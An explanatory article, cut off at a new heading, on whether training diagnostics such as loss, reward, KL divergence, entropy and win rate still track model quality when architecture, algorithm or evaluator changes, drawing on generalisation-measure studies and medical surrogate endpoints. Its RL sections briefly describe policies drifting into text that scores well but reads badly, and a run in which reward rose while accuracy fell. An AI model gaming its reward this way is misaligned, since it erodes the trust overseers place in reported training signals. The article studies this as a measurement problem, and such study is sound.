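# How Often Training Diagnostics in Alignment Papers Survive a Change of Method

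## What is a training diagnostic, and when does it survive a change of method?

A training diagnostic is a number that researchers read during or just after the training of a language model and take as a sign of how good the model is. Alignment papers rely on a handful: loss and perplexity (how badly the model predicts text), reward (a score for its responses), win rate (how often a judge prefers those responses to another model's), policy entropy (how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are) and KL divergence (how far training has moved the model from its starting point). Most of these take little extra work to obtain because training computes them anyway. A diagnostic's target is what it stands for, such as the share of unseen test problems the finished model solves or the quality of its answers as people judge them, and this takes more work to measure.

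Researchers usually come to trust a diagnostic while using one training method, and then they change the architecture, model size, algorithm, or judge. A diagnostic survives such a change of method if it still moves in the same direction as the target, and closely enough to be useful. Studies often express that closeness as a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

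### The stages of training and the numbers they produce

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens that really do come next in a huge body of text become more probable. The loss measures progress. RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives it as a negative log-likelihood summed over the text; training logs usually divide by the number of tokens $T$:

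$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss $L$ is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 = 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$, which is 4 here. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens.

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, and its recipes vary. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical modern recipe as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The proportions of data used for each stage have also changed. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 example responses, 100,000 prompts with comparisons and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The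 open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pretraining loss to example responses. The trainer leaves the prompt's tokens out of the average, so an SFT loss of 1.2 and a pretraining loss of 1.2 are averages over different kinds of text. The SFT model often becomes the reference model, a fixed model used to measure drift in later stages.

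The next step in the classic recipe is a reward model, which gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training data are pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The loss is

$$L_{R} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the first response wins, and a loss of 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 imply exactly the same. Only differences count, so a reward of 2 means nothing outside the reward model that produced it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used open-source training library, lists what such a run logs: loss, accuracy (how often the chosen response scores higher) and the minimum, mean and maximum reward. Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, a set of course slides,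 has students train a reward model and watch the reward margin, the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model, now called the policy and seen as a distribution over responses, generates answers; a reward model or a checking program scores them; the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a restraint the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so many recipes subtract a penalty. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the penalised reward as

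$$r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

with $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A response with a score of 2, a log-probability 10 higher than under the reference model and a $\beta$ of 0.05 ends up with a reward of 1.5. Both 2 and 1.5 are "the reward". Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* logs them under separate names and advises that the penalised one "should keep going up" if training works.

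The average of that log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. At a single position in the text, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines it as a sum over every token $a$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{a} p(a)\,\big(\log p(a) - \log q(a)\big)$$

where $p(a)$ is the policy's probability for that token and $q(a)$ the reference model's. If the reference model splits two tokens 50/50 and the policy splits them 80/20, the divergence is 0.19. Swapping the two models gives 0.22, so the order matters.

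Two algorithms dominate this stage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates an advantage $A$, the amount by which an outcome beat expectations, with the help of a second network that predicts the reward. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the algorithm stops pushing once the token has become 20% more probable. PPO runs log reward, KL divergence, entropy, the losses of both networks and the share of updates that hit the limit.

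Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In GRPO, if one of four answers is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get -0.58 each. The advantages in a group add up to zero. The logged loss is therefore zero at every step, however good or bad the answers are, if the responses have equal length, the run has no KL penalty and each batch is used for only one update. Anyone used to watching the loss in pretraining will learn nothing from it in GRPO. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes more useful log entries, including the mean reward, the response length, the entropy and the fraction of samples that come from groups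 with identical rewards, from which the policy learns nothing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling, and trains on the preference pairs themselves:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both terms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, from about 8% of the way through a run, shows a loss of 0.684, a chosen reward of 0.054 and a rejected reward of 0.032. The logged margin is 0.002, about a tenth of the difference between those rewards, presumably because of an extra scaling factor. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* warns that DPO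 usually widens the margin by making rejected responses less probable, and seldom by making chosen ones more probable.

Best-of-n involves no training. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it returns the one that scored 0.7, while one picked at random would score 0.425 on average. Lambert points out that one can still measure the KL divergence between the selected responses and another policy, so best-of-n can be compared with PPO.

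Win rate comes in once there is a model to test. A human or another language model compares its responses with a rival's:

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

If a tie counts as half a win, sixty wins, ten ties and thirty losses give a win rate of 65%. This is a convention, and some papers drop ties instead. To check its PPO code, Hugging Face trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model. Chen and colleagues call human win rate the gold standard, but note that it is expensive and depends on who the raters are.

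### One name, several quantities

Policy entropy is the average, over the tokens of a response, of

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

with $p(a)$ again the policy's probability for token $a$. An 80/20 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.50, and a 50/50 split 0.69. Low entropy means that the model finds its own continuations predictable, which, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* stresses, does not make them right.

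Not every log reports this average. Hugging Face's PPO code reports two entropies. One is an average over next-token distributions during the update, and the other is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all the sampled tokens in a response. For a 200-token response at 0.5 per token, the two would be about 0.5 and 100. The DPO code measures entropy on the responses in the dataset, while the GRPO code measures it on responses that the policy has just generated. Someone who compares the entropy curves of a DPO paper and a GRPO paper may therefore be comparing different quantities.

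KL divergence has a different problem, which is that it may not be logged. Hugging Face's GRPO code sets the penalty $\beta$ to zero by default and logs the divergence only when the penalty is on. *PopuLoRA* (2026), which trains a population of models on problems they generate for one another, leaves out the KL plot because the KL term is zero at every step with no penalty. The penalty is zero, but the policies may still have drifted far from the starting model.

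### Three uses of a diagnostic

Researchers use the same number for three jobs: to watch a single run, to rank runs of one recipe, and to compare different methods.

Monitoring a training run is mostly a way to check whether the policy is changing. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a looped language model, which passes its data through the same layers several times. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the KL divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084, and the gradient norm (the size of the change that each training step calls for) stayed near 0.6. In a run on the harder MATH problems, the divergence reached only 0.003, the norm was near 0.1, and the policy hardly moved. In four more runs at a lower learning rate, the divergence was still near 0.0002 after as many as 421 steps. Values that small are a good reason to stop a run early. Larger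 values show that the policy is changing, which it must do to get either better or worse.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a run that damaged a model trained on scores from a grading rubric. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. On separate validation prompts, the score peaked at 0.795 and dropped to 0.629. The KL divergence stayed bounded and the responses kept to the required format throughout, so the decline showed up in neither, though entropy did fall along with the late scores. The reward in that run fell along with quality as measured by the same rubric, but Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

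A diagnostic can work well for ranking runs of one recipe even when its value has no absolute meaning. Suppose a team trains the same model ten times with different learning rates and keeps the run with the best diagnostic. Whatever sets the diagnostic's scale (the tokeniser, the reward model, $\beta$) is the same in all ten runs, so it cancels out when they are compared, but it does not cancel out between different methods.

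An invented example makes the difference visible. Two methods, A and B, have three runs each.

| Run | Diagnostic | Quality | Rank by diagnostic | Rank by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| B1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Within method A the diagnostic orders the runs perfectly, and within method B it does so again, so the rank correlation is 1 in each. Pool the six runs and every one has ranks that differ by 3. Spearman's rho, a common rank correlation, is then

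$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 54}{6\times 35} \approx -0.54$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a run's two ranks and $n$ the number of runs. Of the fifteen possible pairs of runs, six lie within one method and the diagnostic gets them all right. Nine set a run of A against a run of B, and it gets all nine wrong. A team that used it to choose a method would pick B, whose best run is worse than A's worst.

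A diagnostic might equal quality minus 3 in method A and quality plus 4 in method B. Experiments within one method can show that the diagnostic rises with quality, but they contain no information about the constant, and a comparison between methods depends on it. The constants here differ by 7, so if no run of A is more than 5 points better than a run of B, the diagnostic scores every run of B above every run of A, even when the A run is better. So no amount of evidence that a diagnostic is good for watching runs, or for ranking runs of one method, establishes that it can compare methods.

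A pooled correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction. If A's qualities were 3, 2, 1 and B's were 6, 5, 4, with the same diagnostic values as before, the pooled correlation would be +0.54, even though the diagnostic would rank the runs within each method in exactly reverse order.

### What can change, and what can survive

Seven kinds of change of method matter for alignment papers. Each can move a diagnostic without an equal move in quality.

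| What changes | Example | How the diagnostic can come loose |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An ordinary transformer gives way to a looped one | Equal loss may go with different skills |
| Scale | From one billion parameters to seventy billion | The gap between two recipes may shrink or reverse |
| Training data | From web pages to textbooks | Loss falls on test text that resembles the new data |
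| Optimiser | One rule for updating the weights replaces another | Runs reach the same loss with different weights |
| Training algorithm | From PPO to GRPO or DPO | "Reward" and "entropy" become names for other calculations |
| Base model | From one family of pretrained models to another | Tokenisers and starting entropy differ |
| Evaluator | A new reward model or judge | The zero point, the unit or the taste differs |

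Two models with different tokenisers can predict a passage equally well and still differ in per-token loss and perplexity. Suppose both assign the passage the same total probability, with a negative log-likelihood of 200, but one tokeniser cuts it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first model has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2.

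Survival is also a matter of degree. At a minimum, a higher value should still go with a better model, but even this can fail within a single training run. Chen and colleagues studied ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Early in preference training, while the policy was close to the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. Once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, they became negatively correlated.

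A diagnostic's correlation can keep the same direction after a change of method but weaken so much that the diagnostic becomes a poor basis for choosing between two models. Suppose Kendall's tau, a rank correlation built from pairs, falls from 0.9 to 0.2. If there are no ties, the diagnostic has gone from ordering 95% of pairs correctly to ordering 60% correctly.

In the strictest sense, a diagnostic survives only if its fitted curve or threshold carries over, so that a given value means the same under the new method. Entropy shows how this can fail. *JustRL* (2025) reports a successful run on a small reasoning model in which entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training with no trend, and describes this as healthy. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025), which trained two Qwen3 models with a different algorithm, describes healthy entropy as falling gradually and settling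 at a small positive level. An alarm set to go off when entropy falls below 1.0 would suit the first recipe but could go off during a good run of the second.

A diagnostic can keep its direction and full strength under a new method and still be useless for comparing that method with the old one. In the invented example, the diagnostic rose one for one with quality under both A and B, and only the constant changed. Direction and strength are enough for ranking runs within the new method. To choose between the methods, a researcher also needs the scale to carry over, or at least to shift by less than the difference in quality they hope to detect.

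## How is survival measured, and what did the largest test find?

To measure survival, researchers train many models that differ in controlled ways and score how well the diagnostic agrees with the target. The largest controlled tests use small image classifiers, which take so little compute that researchers can train thousands of them. The target in these tests is the generalisation gap, a network's error rate on new images minus its error rate on the images it trained on. The diagnostics are generalisation measures, which are numbers calculated from a trained network that theory or experience links to a small gap. These measures do not include reward, win rate or KL divergence. The tests are useful for alignment papers mostly because of their design and because they show how often diagnostics failed after quite small changes.

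### Averaging over small changes

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied seven hyperparameters (choices the researcher makes before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Each took three values (depth, for instance, was two, four or eight blocks of layers), giving 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 combinations. Repeat runs and a second dataset, the house numbers of SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

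Every network trained until its training loss reached about 0.01. If they had all trained for the same number of steps instead, some would have fitted the training images more closely than others, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap.

To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's tau. For $n$ networks with measure values $\mu_i$ and gaps $g_i$,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i-g_j)$$

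where sgn is +1 for a positive number and -1 for a negative one. Each pair of networks adds +1 if the measure and the gap order it the same way and -1 if they do not.

A single tau over the whole pool can make a poor measure look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that orders networks of different depth perfectly but guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would reach a tau of 0.362 in their pool. They therefore also calculated tau within groups of three networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. Each hyperparameter has 729 such groups, and the average tau over them is its score, $\psi$. The average of the seven $\psi$ scores is the overall score, $\Psi$, which is only 0.11 for the hypothetical measure.

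The table gives $\psi$ for five of the measures, with $\Psi$ in the last column. A positive number means that a larger value of the measure goes with a larger gap, as expected from theory.

| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimiser | Weight decay | Width | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
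| Training loss | 0.44 | -0.40 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Number of weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | -0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | -0.17 | -0.15 |
| Spectral bound | -0.26 | -0.76 | -0.67 | -0.91 | -0.13 | -0.07 | -0.24 | -0.43 |

Sharpness, which reflects how small a change to a network's weights can raise its training error to 10%, did best. Its $\Psi$ of 0.52 means that it ordered about 76% of pairs correctly. The true gaps, with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 added, would have scored 0.49. The spectral bound, which combines the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, was negatively correlated with the gap for all seven hyperparameters, even though it comes from a theorem that limits the gap.

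The path norm, which adds up the products of squared weights along every route through the network, has a respectable average score of 0.31. Its score for a change of depth is 0.93, which contributes far more to that average than the score for any other hyperparameter. The score for a change of learning rate is 0.05, so someone who has changed the learning rate learns almost nothing from the path norm.

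### Sign-error and the worst setting

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because they held that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest prediction, and an average hides weak predictions. They trained a similar type of network in 1,000 configurations, combining five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. They excluded about 300 of the 10,000 runs because those runs failed to fit the training data.

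The unit of their analysis is a setting: two configurations that differ in exactly one hyperparameter, such as depth 2 against depth 3 with everything else equal. For one run from each side, with measure values $C$ and $C'$ and gaps $G$ and $G'$, the sign-error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - \mathrm{sgn}(G'-G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C'-C)\big]$$

Suppose the measure rises from 10 to 12 when the network gets deeper, while the gap falls from 20% to 17%. The signs are +1 and -1, their product is -1, and the sign-error is 1. If both had risen or both had fallen, the sign-error would be 0. Ten runs at each depth give 100 pairs, and the sign-error of the setting is the average over them. A score of 0 means the measure always moves in the same direction as the gap, 0.5 is what a coin flip would average, and 1 means the measure always moves in the opposite direction. Without ties, the score is $(1-\tau)/2$ for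 those pairs.

Some differences in the gap are due to chance, because a test set of 10,000 images only estimates a network's true error rate. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore discard pairs whose gaps are too similar and give more weight to pairs whose gaps differ more. For a test set of this size, the minimum difference is about two percentage points. They drop a setting if its remaining pairs carry the weight of fewer than 12 full pairs.

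They applied this to 24 measures and over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. The total appears to count each setting in both directions, since the five hyperparameters allow 8,000 distinct settings with 100 pairs each, or 800,000 pairs. The pairs also share the same 10,000 networks, so they amount to far fewer than 1.6 million independent observations.

All 24 measures had a worst-case sign-error of 1.0, meaning that in at least one setting, each measure got the direction wrong in every pair that counted.

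An average can hide this. For example, a hypothetical measure might have a sign-error of 0.05 in nine settings and 1.0 in a tenth. Its mean is (9 × 0.05 + 1.0)/10 = 0.145, which looks good, but its worst case is 1.0. A researcher whose change of method matches the tenth setting would pick the worse network every time.

The measures were most reliable when training-set size changed. Most of them correctly predicted that more data would shrink the gap. This is partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided each measure by the square root of the number of training examples (or did the equivalent), which lowers it as the data grow. Even so, some measures based on the overall size of the weights rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

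The effects of width and depth were much harder to predict. The worst-case error for width was close to 1 for all measures, but the evidence is limited. Widening these networks usually changed the gap too little to predict, so only 328 of 4,000 width settings remained after noise filtering (here too, each setting seems to count twice).

There was more to predict when depth changed, and many measures were wrong in most settings. A variant of sharpness, one of the better measures, did well when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR-10. The path norm predicted the effect of depth without error on SVHN, so a test on that dataset alone would have missed its errors elsewhere.

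### Is the worst case a fair score?

The argument for worst-case scoring is that a team changes one particular thing and needs the diagnostic to hold for that change. A good average over other changes does not help. The average also depends on which settings the study includes. If Dziugaite and colleagues had added more training-set sizes, the mean errors would probably have fallen without any measure becoming more reliable.

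Looking for the worst case also shows the conditions under which a measure fails. On SVHN, Dziugaite and colleagues traced one measure's failures on depth to ten settings, all of them very wide networks trained with low learning rates on only 6,250 images. A score of 1.0 is unlikely to result from bad luck with seeds, since the measure has to be wrong for every counted pair of runs, with up to ten runs on each side.

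A drawback of a worst-case score is that it can only get worse as a study adds settings. If a measure had a 0.1% chance of complete failure in each setting, independently, a study with 1,000 settings would find at least one failure 63% of the time. The measure would then receive the same score of 1.0 as one that fails everywhere. This happened in the study, where all 24 measures tied, although some were right in most settings and others in few.

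The result also depends on how finely a study divides its settings. In an appendix, Dziugaite and colleagues merged all settings with the same change (say, depth 2 to 3), regardless of the other hyperparameters. The worst-case error of some measures then fell well below 1. This test is easier and masks failures, as they point out, but it may better suit a user who wants to know whether a measure usually still works when a block of layers is added.

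Worst-case scoring tests whether a diagnostic works under every change, and the 2020 results show that none of the 24 measures does. The share of settings with a sign-error below 0.5 is a better measure of how often a diagnostic survives, and it is 90% in the invented case. Dziugaite and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of errors for each measure, along with the mean and the 90th percentile, which is more informative than any single number.

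A diagnostic can carry information about its target and still predict the wrong direction in particular comparisons. In a separate analysis, Dziugaite and colleagues fitted one straight line per measure to predict the size of the gap across all 1,000 configurations. Many measures predicted it better than a constant guess did, even when judged by their worst configuration.

### What happened to the best measures

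Sharpness had ranked highest in 2019, so it received the most scrutiny. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on larger and more modern models. They used versions of sharpness that stay the same when the weights are rescaled without changing what the network computes, which answers an old objection to the measure. They compared only models of the same architecture, which is an easier test than comparing across architectures.

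The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Another test used 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies' error rates on one set of trick questions ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

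They then returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNets, a common type of convolutional network. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), sharpness correlated closely with test error. Across the groups, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and -0.36 for another. As with the invented methods A and B, the rankings were good within each group but poor between groups.

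Their explanation is that sharpness mostly follows the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter networks. When a ResNet trains from scratch, a higher learning rate can also improve generalisation, so flatness and quality go together. When someone fine-tunes a pretrained model, a high learning rate still produces a flatter model, but it can also destroy useful features and hurt performance on unfamiliar images, which makes the flatter model the worse one.

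The path norm, another of the better measures of 2019, also depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a ResNet on small pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. With SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three recipes. This fits the 2019 table, where the path norm's lowest scores are for learning rate and optimiser.

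Zhang and Louis also proved that, for networks with normalisation layers, two different training schedules can produce exactly the same predictions at every step while the weights in one grow far larger. Any diagnostic that depends on the raw size of the weights will differ between the two runs even though the models behave the same.

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that optimisers affect what a network learns, so a good diagnostic ought to respond to them. They agree, but want the response to be in proportion to the change in test error or predictions. They ask anyone proposing a new measure to report how it reacts to the optimiser and learning rate, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps drifting after the network has fitted its training data. Stability alone is not enough, because the number of weights passed their stability test, but in the 2019 study its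 predictions for depth and width were in the wrong direction.

Changing the evaluator can also change how diagnostics rank. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three types of convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered ones. Measures that did well on clean images did not reliably do well on altered ones. One family of measures, based on how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, had an average $\Psi$ of 0.355 for corrupted images in one architecture, but 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two. They also calculated sign-errors, which showed that many measures in the architecture they examined most closely did no better than chance when the learning rate changed, but much better when weight decay changed.

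Sign-error does not measure how much worse a wrong choice is, so Nakai and colleagues added a measure of regret. They used each diagnostic to pick one run from a pool and recorded how far the pick fell short of the best run, on a scale where 0 is the best in the pool and 1 the worst. Random picks averaged 0.39. The best sharpness measure scored 0.13, accuracy on held-out clean images 0.18 and training loss 0.20. Loss on the same held-out images scored 0.44, no better than chance. The target was a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images, which a network can achieve by being mediocre on both. The ranking also depends on a cut-off for training loss that they did not fix in advance. Still, these are the most favourable results for sharpness since 2019, and they come from the kind of small convolutional network on which sharpness first did well.

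The choice of target can also reverse a result. Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, tested 25 measures on breast ultrasound images and varied only the depth of the network. Sharpness and path-norm measures did well again, but some spectral measures that had failed in the earlier studies now correlated positively with the generalisation gap. In one experiment the gap grew with depth while the test error fell, because the shallow networks did poorly on both training and test images. A diagnostic that rises with depth would therefore rise with the gap but move in the opposite direction to the test error. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found that measures based on the distance between an example and the decision boundary also predict generalisation only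 in some circumstances.

### Scores for choosing a model before training it

Two other fields have run large-scale tests of scores that take little compute. These scores come before the main training run, so they are not strictly training diagnostics, but one can also ask whether they survive a change of method.

Transferability scores estimate which of several pretrained models will do best on a new dataset after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning them all. Papers disagreed about which score was best. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) built 715,000 experiments by varying the pool of models, the new dataset and the statistic used to judge the scores. For pairs of experiments that differed in one of these, they calculated how closely the two experiments' rankings of the scores agreed, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none.

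In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, agreement was 0.60 after a change in the pool of models, 0.53 after a change of statistic and 0.23 after a change of dataset. Agreement was higher in image classification, from 0.62 to 0.80. Of the scores compared, LogME was best in 56% of the segmentation experiments and NLEEP in 4%. In classification, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%.

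A third test measured how well the scores predicted which of many small datasets would suit a given model. LogME's average rank correlation was -0.78. Counting the classes in each dataset achieved 0.87, almost as good as the best score. When Agostinelli and colleagues gave all the datasets the same number of classes, LogME's correlation rose to 0.46. The version with unequal class counts had mostly favored scores that respond to the number of classes.

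The figure of 715,000 needs the same caution as the 1.6 million pairs, because the 297,000 segmentation experiments reuse 17 models, each fine-tuned 16 times, in thousands of combinations. A related weakness is that researchers often create small test datasets by sampling from a large one, often with a single random seed. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) examines this by varying the size and sampling of such subsets for medical images.

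Training-free architecture scores rate a network design before any training. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) collects 13 of them for comparison across several families of designs and tasks. Each score needs only one pass of data through the network, which often takes about five seconds. *ZAPS* (2026) reports the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between each of the 13 scores and accuracy for 15,625 designs on CIFAR-10, with values from -0.27 to 0.78. The top score is useful for that family of designs, but someone who picks it after seeing all 13 results should expect it to do less well on another family.

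### Patients and trials

Medical statisticians have a vocabulary for this problem. A drug trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, separated two kinds of validity. At the patient level, a surrogate is valid if patients with better values also do better in the end. At the trial level, it is valid if treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. The trial-level relation has the form

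$$\Delta T_i = a + b\,\Delta S_i + e_i$$

where $\Delta S_i$ is the effect of the treatment in trial $i$ on the surrogate, $\Delta T_i$ its effect on the final outcome, and $e_i$ the error. A useful surrogate has small errors, so that the first effect predicts the second.

A training run corresponds to a patient, and a change of method corresponds to a new treatment. In the example with invented methods A and B, the diagnostic had perfect patient-level validity because it ranked the runs within each method without error, but it had no trial-level validity because moving from A to B raised the diagnostic and lowered quality.

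A treatment can improve a surrogate without reducing deaths, because it may not affect the cause of death or may do harm by another route. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack patients with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and two drugs suppressed the irregular beats. But in the trial's 1991 results, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

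Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*, collected 65 trial-level correlations between a surrogate end point and survival in cancer treatment. More than half were weak, at 0.7 or below.

Sign-error resembles a trial-level test, since it measures whether a change that moves the diagnostic also moves the target in the same direction. But the changes in the 2020 study were mild: another block of layers, a different learning rate, or more data. All the networks belonged to one family and used the same optimiser. Switching from PPO to DPO, or from one reward model to another, is a larger change.

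### How much a few successes prove

At the trial level, the sample size is the number of trials. A single trial with ten thousand patients still gives only one estimate of $\Delta S$ and one of $\Delta T$. Similarly, a thousand runs of one new method show only whether a diagnostic survived one change of method.

Suppose a diagnostic has survived in all $n$ methods that researchers have tried, and let $p$ be the unknown share of methods in which it fails. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

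$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Methods tried, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A diagnostic that works in all five methods tested could still fail in almost half of all methods. Even if its true failure rate were 20%, it would work in all five about a third of the time.

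The calculation assumes that the methods are a random sample of those the reader cares about, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the outcomes are independent. It also assumes that the researchers defined failure before looking at the results. Real tests usually violate these assumptions in ways that make the limits too optimistic. Five methods that share a base model, a dataset and a codebase may succeed or fail together. If they always do, they count as only one method, and the limit is 95%. If authors tend to publish the cases in which a diagnostic worked, the record contains too few failures, and no formula based on the published cases can correct for the missing ones.

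A diagnostic can still be useful after a failure. One failure in 20 methods raises the upper limit on its failure rate from 14% to about 22%, which may be acceptable for deciding which runs to inspect first but too high for deciding which model to release.

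## Does lower loss still mean a better model under another architecture or optimiser?

Teams that compare architectures or optimisers usually compare loss on held-out text. They can measure it at any point in training, and it can show differences between models that are too small to do better than guessing on the tasks that matter. The comparison assumes that models with the same loss have the same ability, whichever method trained them. This holds well for large differences in loss between models that share their pretraining data. It can fail for small differences, and it fails badly for finished models from different developers.

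### One corpus, one curve

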